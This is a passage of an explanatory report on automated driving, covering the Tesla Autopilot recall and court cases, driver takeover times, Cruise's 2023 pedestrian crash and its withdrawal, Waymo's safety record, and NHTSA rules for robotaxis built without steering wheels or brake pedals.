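The recall mostly changed the warnings. Autopilot still did the same driving on the same roads, and drivers still had to supervise it. The exception was the suspension, which temporarily required drivers who had failed to supervise Autopilot to steer for themselves.

A real reversal would have limited where the software could drive. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB had asked carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors already limited its Super Cruise to mapped roads, and Tesla could have sent out a similar restriction with the same update. Owners could have adjusted fairly easily, since the cars had ordinary controls and most owners still drove by hand some of the time. But Tesla had sold the system as usable on ordinary streets and maintained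 that the driver should judge where to use it. NHTSA accepted a remedy that still left that decision to the driver.

### How long it takes to get a driver back

At Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. Researchers have tested how long people need to do this, mostly in simulators, by letting them read or use a phone while the car drives and then sounding an alert.

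Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers needed an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automation. They took longer if they were holding a device or if the situation was less urgent. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in that time.

But that average comes mainly from emergencies, in which people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control on a simulated motorway at 70 mph with no hazard ahead. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took 25.7 seconds, in which the car would travel about 800 metres. A designer who allows only the average time will give many drivers too little time to take over.

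Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take back the controls. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues switched off the automation in a simulator, either at regular intervals or when drivers had looked away from the road for a while. In both conditions, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Their attention to the road settled sooner when the handover was predictable.

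Drivers in a simulator could react more slowly than on a real road because they know nobody can get hurt, or faster because they may expect something to happen in an experiment, so the exact times are uncertain. The more important difference from Autopilot is that all these drivers received a request to take over. At Level 2 the driver has to notice the problem unprompted, and in Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

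### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has long said that Autopilot prevents far more crashes than it causes. If that is true, narrowing its use could lead to more deaths. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas without it and a US average of one for every 702,000 miles.

The main problem is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it. Suppose Autopilot made no difference to crash rates, and that every car crashed once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 800,000 miles elsewhere. If drivers used Autopilot only on motorways, it would average one crash per 4 million miles. If a fifth of their manual miles were on motorways, manual driving would average one per 952,000 miles, so Autopilot would appear more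 than four times as safe.

The national average is an even worse comparison because it includes older cars without automatic braking and a different mix of drivers. It is also based on crashes reported to the police, while Tesla counts those that set off an airbag or similar restraint. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, much of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. In 2024 IIHS examined crash records for Nissan and BMW cars with comparable systems and found no convincing evidence that the systems prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by emergency braking and other standard features.

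None of this proves that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. Tesla has records that could settle the question, including where and when each car was driving, but the averages it publishes are not enough. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether the yearly gain from restricting Autopilot, as defined in the reversal sum, would be positive.

### The Miami verdict

Courts have had to divide the blame without that answer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla said this had overridden the system. He testified that he had trusted the car to warn him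 of anything in the way and brake.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put most of the fault on the driver but 33 percent on Tesla, whereas Vasquez had taken all the blame in her case. The award against Tesla came to about $243 million, with $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The company argued that it should not pay for what a distracted driver did. The jury decided that Autopilot's design and the way Tesla introduced it had helped make him inattentive.

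The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, with support from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and other business groups. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The source for their request is 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Applying that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce the total to about $170 million.

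Tesla has settled most similar cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026 it settled the case over the California fire engine crash, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed.

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why early reports need caution. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and NHTSA added the crash to nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB then found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

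### Moving liability away from the driver's seat

Lawmakers can also decide who is responsible before a crash happens. Since 2017, Germany has allowed drivers of suitably automated cars to take their attention off the road, but they must stay ready to take over when the car signals them to or when obvious circumstances require it. After a crash, people could still dispute whether the circumstances were obvious.

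Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The company behind the system becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be guilty of offences such as dangerous driving or speeding while the car is driving itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

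The car may still ask the user to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. It must give the user enough time to do so and be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. The immunity ends when the user takes control or the time runs out. Under a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after a request before it begins to stop. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed that deadline, so the ability to stop safely matters more than the exact time allowed.

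Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays injured people before any dispute over the software is settled. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

The Act would not have protected either Vasquez or McGee. Uber's car was a prototype that needed a safety driver, and a Tesla on Autopilot requires supervision, so the person at the wheel would still have counted as the driver in both cases. For such cases, the Act mainly makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could confuse people into thinking the car drives itself. Most of its provisions depend on detailed regulations, and the government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

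### Tesla without a supervisor

In the United States, investigations of supervised driving have continued while Tesla has begun to operate cars without a human supervisor. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or changing into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua news agency dispatch carried by 新浪汽车. NHTSA had opened a similar investigation a year earlier, after four crashes in poor visibility.

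Carscoops reported that by February 2026 Tesla was running cars on public roads in Austin, Texas, with nobody at the wheel. In October NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused the company's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency estimated that the fleet in question had about 1,000 vehicles. Tesla has also designed the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals for a supervisor to use. When a Robotaxi speeds, there is no driver to blame, so it is much harder for the company that runs it to shift responsibility.

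## Robotaxis: Cruise's withdrawal and Waymo's growth

Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carried passengers without a human driver well before Tesla did. Both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. These were Level 4 services, in which a passenger could ask the car to pull over but could not steer or brake. Cruise ended its driverless passenger service after a crash that October, while Waymo now has about 4,000 cars.

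### The crash of October 2, 2023

A human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision. The car slowed only slightly before it ran over the woman, and then it stopped.

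Few people would have blamed the car if it had stayed there, but it started moving again with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on the type of collision it detected. Staying protects anyone lying near the car, while pulling over clears the lane and makes a second crash less likely. Fortune (2024) reported that the woman had fallen out of view of the system that detects objects by laser, and that the software wrongly registered a side impact. The car therefore pulled over. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

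Nobody could have overruled the car in the few seconds this took. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its recall summary, NHTSA said the fault could recur whenever a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

### What regulators were not told

The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and city officials and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and the staff did not mention it aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. These findings come from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired. The firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

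The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about those at General Motors. The report also looks too favorable to Cruise now, because in November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

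California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, with immediate effect and no end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It had taken a milder step that August, when it had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. San Francisco could not suspend the service itself because state agencies issue the permits.

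Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in other states within days. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 it put some cars back on the road with employees at the wheel. The employees drove by hand at first and later supervised the software.

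### Why Cruise could stop so quickly

Cruise owned all its cars and could take them off the road. Few people depended on them, and drivers for Uber, Lyft and taxi firms still worked the same streets, so the DMV did not have to find replacements.

General Motors ended the service for good on December 10, 2024, when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work. In its announcement, GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business, and the growing competition. *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024) reports that the company had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016. GM could not recover that money by either staying or leaving, so it does not count as a cost of reversal. The company expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving, but mainly had to pay for the closure and give up any future profits. Those losses fell on its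 shareholders and on Cruise's workers, and GM did not need any other company's agreement to leave.

Cruise's withdrawal returned less driving to people than it might seem. General Motors moved Cruise's engineers to its driver-assistance systems, and San Franciscans who liked driverless taxis could switch to Waymo.

### How large Waymo has become

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to expand to 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly with $5 billion it had just borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas and preparing to open in about a dozen more (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

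Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026 in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

Waymo's share of local ride-hailing is harder to establish because the companies do not publish comparable figures. The data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo took 27 percent of ride-hailing bookings within its San Francisco service area in April 2025, when its national fleet was less than half its current size.

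### Waymo's crash record

The newest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer of these crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent), and 91 percent fewer in which an airbag went off (76 to 98 percent).

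Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions it published. The last column gives 95 percent intervals, which allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

| Crash outcome | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
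| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raise the injury-crash figure for human drivers, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

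Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it says its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

The best independent check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body. For their preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies. Companies must report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers usually don't, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They set aside 78 percent as too minor.

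Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (interval 60 to 75 percent). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The judgments were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

Researchers can also compare the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. If one type falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share shrinks. In Waymo's data, intersection crashes would make up about 39 percent of human drivers' injury crashes, but they make up 8 percent of Waymo's. Rear-end crashes have a larger share among Waymo's crashes, 48 percent compared with 17 percent for human drivers, and in the IIHS data the other driver usually ran into the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) applies this method to every company that reports driverless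 crashes. Its results are consistent with the mileage studies, but the method cannot show whether a company's cars crash less often overall.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate it at 1.27. Without unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars work.

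Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it relies on a model that its own staff helped to build. In San Francisco, injury crashes were 90 percent less frequent than with human drivers by Waymo's figures, and 76 percent less frequent by IIHS's. For crashes of all severities, IIHS found that the rate there was only 35 percent lower. In Austin it found a rate 3 percent higher than for human drivers, though from very few crashes.

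Both benchmarks also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they compare Waymo with actual driving. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the service, but it does not show whether Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

Waymo's injury figures are also lower partly because about half its cars in the IIHS sample had no occupants to be hurt. But this cannot explain most of the advantage, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by just as much.

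A more serious limitation is where the cars were driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that they kept to urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. Neither comparison covers freeways, which Waymo's cars now use, or cities with much snow.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

When a car's software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a request for help to a person in a remote centre. The person might say whether a road is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle. The software still controls the steering and brakes, and can reject the suggestion. Waymo says an outside auditor confirmed that this arrangement follows the industry's best practices and that the cars count as autonomous.

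Remote staff can therefore free a stuck car but cannot prevent a crash that unfolds in a second or two. A car at 30 mph travels about 27 metres in two seconds, which is too little time for a person to understand the picture and reply. In military terms, people are in the loop for some slow decisions but out of the loop for sudden hazards.

The arrangement also works only if few cars need help at once. In early 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Cruise relied on people more than many riders realised. Its chief executive said in 2023 that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time.

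### The same fault in every car

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service until the next day and later changed the software to account for widespread power cuts.

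Human drivers also make mistakes at dead traffic lights, but they don't all make the same one at the same moment. When robotaxis share driving software, one fault can appear in thousands of cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admitted that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo had already updated every affected car, but Austin's school district reported further violations after the update.

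Two more recalls followed in 2026. On April 20 an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed but still drove into a flooded road, which led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. The software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

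A shared driver is also much easier to correct. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, according to its report to NHTSA (2026). Transport Topics reported that it also temporarily suspended service in the city. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it could restrict what the software was allowed to decide within hours, whereas Tesla had let its customers opt in to part of its Autopilot remedy.

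### Proposals to require a human on board

In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills that would have required a trained human in self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters union supported them to protect safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, arguing in 2023 that state regulators already had enough authority.

The requirement for a human driver has lasted longer in New York because it was already in state law. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the next month for lack of support in the legislature. It seems easier to keep a human driver where the law already requires one than to bring one back.

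Such a rule would be expensive for Waymo. If each of its 4,000 cars ran 16 hours a day and an attendant cost $25 an hour, the bill would be $584 million a year. For 20,000 cars, it would be nearly $3 billion.

An attendant could drive a stranded car out of an intersection, which would have helped during the power cut. Otherwise, the job would resemble that of Uber's safety driver, and the track experiment by Victor and colleagues suggests that even an attentive person might react too late in an emergency. The evidence for Waymo's safety comes from cars with nobody at the wheel, and there is little reason to expect an attendant to make them much safer.

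### What suspending Waymo would cost

California's DMV could still suspend Waymo's permits in a day, as it did with Cruise. The main difference is that a suspension would now probably cause more injuries. Cruise's cars had driven far fewer miles without a driver when the DMV suspended them than Waymo's have now, so the evidence on whether they prevented injuries was much weaker.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives Waymo's total as about 220 million miles at the end of March 2026. By the end of June it was 271.3 million, a pace of about 200 million miles a year. Average human drivers covering that distance would have about 620 more injury crashes a year than Waymo's cars by Waymo's figures, or about 240 more by IIHS's.

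The number of deaths would be much smaller. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about four a year over Waymo's mileage. Even if Waymo's cars were never in a fatal crash, suspending them for a year would therefore lead to only about four more fatal crashes. If Waymo had 20,000 cars, each driving as much as its cars do today, a year's suspension would lead to about 22.

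These estimates are probably too high, since human drivers might drive fewer empty miles and professional drivers may be safer than average. But they give a rough test for when a suspension is worthwhile. By these estimates, two weeks without Waymo would lead to 9 to 24 more injury crashes. A fault that threatened more harm than that in the same two weeks would justify stopping the whole fleet, unless a narrower restriction could contain it.

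It would still be easy to find enough drivers to replace Waymo's California service. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, about 4,500 would be needed, and the state has roughly 800,000 ride-hailing drivers, many of them part-time. Most other adults also still drive, so they have kept the skill. The loss would affect San Francisco more, because Waymo has a large share of rides there, and fares would probably rise until more drivers came. For some blind passengers it would be more than an inconvenience, because human drivers have refused to carry their guide dogs.

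Replacing Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers will become harder if the fleet grows. Drivers who lose work to Waymo may move away or take other jobs, and fewer newcomers will replace them. At five times today's ridership, California would need more than 22,000 full-time drivers to replace the robotaxis, concentrated in a few cities.

The money already invested should not affect the decision, just as the $10 billion invested in Cruise should not have affected General Motors' decision. In practice, that money gives Waymo and its lenders a strong reason to fight a long suspension. At 7 percent interest, for example, $5 billion of debt costs $350 million a year whether or not the cars are running.

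Waymo could reduce the disruption by putting employees behind the wheel, as Cruise did in 2024. Waymo's current cars still have steering wheels and pedals, unlike the robotaxi of its competitor Zoox.

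## Cars built without a steering wheel or brake pedal

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, runs an electric robotaxi with four inward-facing seats and no place for a driver. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab also has no fixed steering wheel or pedals. After Cruise lost its permits, it put employees behind the wheel, which Zoox could not do in this vehicle.

### Rules written for hands and feet

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. But a company may not sell a vehicle that fails any applicable federal safety standard. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, NHTSA acknowledged that many of these standards suit the hardware of the 1970s and 1980s.

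The brake standard, FMVSS 135, dates from 1995. It requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary. No federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. Other standards are written for cars with a driver. For instance, engineers test stability control by turning the steering wheel in a set pattern.

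A company whose vehicle cannot meet the standards may ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. It must establish one of four grounds, and NHTSA must also find the exemption to be in the public interest. Zoox argued that the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets them, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). An exemption on this ground covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period.

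### The Zoox exemption

Zoox had first tried to avoid needing an exemption by certifying that its robotaxi met every standard. NHTSA investigated that claim and, in August 2025, settled the matter by granting a narrower exemption for research and demonstrations. Zoox had to remove or cover its statements of compliance and could not charge fares, so it gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. The company says more than half a million people have ridden in its vehicles.

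On July 30, 2026, NHTSA approved a commercial exemption, lasting until July 31, 2028, from parts of eight standards. The limit is 2,500 vehicles a year, or 5,000 in total, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, incorrectly gave the limit as 2,500 over the two years.

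The exemption requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops and to keep its remote operators in the United States, and it bars the company from selling the vehicles to the public, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. It can also take the milder step of revising the "Operational Authorizations" that Zoox needs to operate, which the formal grant from NHTSA (2026) allows it to do as the software develops.

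Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge passengers. It planned to introduce fares in Las Vegas in August and still needed permits in California, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*.

### The pedal and steering-wheel proposals

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brakes in vehicles that have no manual driving controls. A self-driving car with a steering wheel would still need a brake pedal.

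Some headlines presented the end of the brake pedal requirement as settled, such as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). According to the article itself, NHTSA had only begun the process of changing the rule. The agency later extended the deadline for public comments to August 26. As of early December, the change is still a proposal, and the pedal requirement remains in force.

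Plans for the steering wheel are less advanced. In a television interview on July 9, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending requirements for a steering wheel in driverless cars, but he gave no date, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). Three weeks later NHTSA announced plans to update several more standards, including those for controls and displays, mirrors and stability control. Together with the changes it had already proposed, these updates would affect seven of the eight standards that Zoox cannot fully meet, all except the one for window glass. NHTSA expects that companies may then no longer need individual exemptions.

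### Tesla's Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, without waiting for the rules to change, Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin and told NHTSA that they met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that claim the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) instead describes about 1,000 Cybercabs going into service in Austin.

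The brake standard still requires a pedal, so it is unclear how the Cybercab could comply. Tesla may have decided that some standards do not apply to the car, and NHTSA is examining how far the certification relied on such decisions. Tesla may also be relying on detachable controls, since NHTSA wrote only that the cars lack "permanently attached" ones. The public cannot check either explanation. Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the published version of the answers contains no information.

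If the audit goes against Tesla, the company could follow Zoox and apply for an exemption. In July NHTSA announced a rule that would let an exemption cover vehicles built before it took effect. A fleet of 1,000 would fit within the yearly limit, though Tesla could not expand much further.

### How a car stops without a driver

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which a crash is unlikely. Ideally it pulls off the road. If it cannot, it should brake smoothly to a stop in its lane, turn on its hazard lights and wait until the company that runs it allows it to continue, according to an industry proposal, *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019). The car must also be able to hold itself still if its power fails. The software has to choose where to stop, and it chose wrongly in the 2023 Cruise crash.

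Passengers can ask the car to stop, but they do not control how it stops. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends that robotaxis offer an emergency stop, an emergency call to the company, or both. After such a call, staff can have the car change its route or pull over, according to WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles*. The brake proposal would not make these recommendations compulsory. NHTSA said it was "taking no position" for now on how passengers should be able to stop a car or how the car should respond. It would deal with dangerous designs through its power to investigate defects, usually after something has gone wrong.

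A stop button is hard to design because a frightened passenger may press it on a fast road where stopping is more dangerous than driving on. The passenger may also be drunk, or a child riding alone. If the software is allowed to delay the stop until it finds a safer place, the passenger depends on the software even in an emergency it has not recognised.

Emergency crews depend on the company's preparations, and Zoox gave NHTSA a response guide, a rescue sheet and training material for them. The proposed brake rule would require the parking brake to hold the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes by mechanical means alone. This would protect people working around a car that has lost power, but crews who want to push the car out of the way need to know how to release the brake without a lever in the cabin.

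### Testing brakes without a pedal

Today a test driver or a machine presses the pedal, and engineers measure how far the car travels from that moment until it stops. Under NHTSA's proposal, they would instead send an electronic braking command and measure from the moment of transmission. The required distances stay the same. From 100 km/h, a car with cool brakes must stop within 70 metres, which takes an average deceleration of

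speed² ÷ (2 × distance) = 27.8² ÷ 140 ≈ 5.5 m/s².

After repeated braking has heated the brakes, the car must manage at least one of two stops within 89 metres.

In Automotive Testing Technology International, the safety engineer Ganesh Shete described two unsolved problems in testing the brakes of cars without a pedal. First, engineers have not agreed on an electronic equivalent of a driver stamping on the pedal, so each manufacturer would specify its own command for maximum braking. Outside testers would need details of the manufacturer's internal signals to reproduce it. Second, automated brakes can compensate for overheating by pressing harder. NHTSA has not decided whether testers should leave this function on to see how the car would perform in use, or turn it off to see how much the brakes themselves have weakened.

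More importantly, the test begins only once the software has decided to brake, so it would not detect a delay in recognising a pedestrian. At 100 km/h, a car travels another 28 metres for each second of delay. For human drivers, the licensing system is supposed to cover recognising hazards and deciding to brake. NHTSA is paying $5 million towards a three-year project to help develop the first standards for how well automated cars drive. The project is due to end around the middle of 2029, a year after the Zoox exemption expires.

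### Arguments over removing the controls

The first reasons to remove the controls are space and cost. Without a driver's position, Zoox can seat four people facing one another and avoid paying for parts that nobody should use. The savings on a wheel and pedals are probably small compared with the cost of the sensors and computers, so the freedom to redesign the cabin may matter more.

NHTSA also sees a safety benefit in removing the controls, because a passenger could press a pedal by accident or as a prank and interfere with the software. Removing them makes responsibility clearer too, because nobody riding in a Zoox could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the company.

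The strongest objections come from the state officials who register vehicles and police the roads. Their association, AAMVA (2026), asked NHTSA in a comment on the brake proposal to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency crews, and to let those brakes override the software in an emergency. It also wanted the agency to decide how passengers could stop the car before dropping the pedal requirement. AAMVA gave no figures on how often emergency crews have needed the pedal in a driverless car.

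Removing the steering wheel and brake pedal affects passengers less than it affects emergency crews and company staff. A Waymo has both controls, but its riders may not sit in the driver's seat, and many robotaxi passengers cannot drive anyway. A well-designed stop button would help them more than a pedal. Crews and staff can drive a robotaxi that has these controls out of an intersection when its software fails. If a Zoox stops there and its software cannot move it, somebody has to tow it. A socket for portable controls that only trained people could use would solve much of this problem.

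On the day it proposed the new brake rule, NHTSA withdrew a plan for a voluntary programme in which companies would have reported more about their automated cars in return for possible exemptions. Carmakers had said the reporting was too burdensome, while the National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join.

### Why the hardware is hard to reverse

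If a robotaxi's software proves unsafe, the owner can hire drivers unless the vehicle was built without a steering wheel or brake pedal. In that case, the owner can keep relying on the software, rebuild the vehicle or scrap it.

Zoox owns and runs its whole fleet, so if the software has a fault, the company can correct it or keep the cars off certain roads. NHTSA can also narrow what it authorises. These measures would be enough for many faults. Zoox recently recalled its software over how the cars drove in heavy smoke, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. But if the software were unsafe on ordinary streets, the cars would have to stay parked until engineers fixed it.

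Rebuilding its cars for a human driver looks unrealistic for Zoox. Its exemption covers windscreen defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior padding, glass and crash protection, and the company would have to revisit most of these to create a safe place for a driver. It would also have to turn a seat around and install steering controls, so a new car would probably be cheaper. The Cybercab might be easier to convert if its seats and structure leave room for a steering column, but adding controls on the production line would cost Tesla far less than adding them to finished cars.

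Leaving out the steering wheel and brake pedal makes it much more expensive to return to human drivers. Suppose a company with 5,000 robotaxis wants to switch back. It needs three drivers for each car, and recruiting and training them costs $3,000 each, or $45 million in total. If the cars have steering wheels, that is most of the switching cost. If they do not, the company must also buy 5,000 ordinary cars. At $40,000 each, they raise the cost to $245 million, not counting the fares lost while the company waits for them. To recover that over four years, the return to drivers would have to be worth more than $61 million a year after wages, compared with about $11 million for cars with steering wheels. A gain of $30 million a year would therefore justify bringing drivers back only if the cars had steering wheels.

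The lock-in comes from the price of replacement cars, not from the money already spent on the robotaxis. The company bears most of the cost of replacement as long as its passengers can book other rides, as Cruise's passengers could.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, had planned to use the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals. GM ended work on the Origin in 2024, before it had a fleet to replace. Transport Topics reported that GM did so partly because it did not know whether regulators would accept the missing controls. GM chose the next Chevrolet Bolt instead, an ordinary car with a driver's seat, and closed the robotaxi business a few months later. The slow exemption process had frustrated GM, but it also kept the company from building thousands of vehicles without manual controls.

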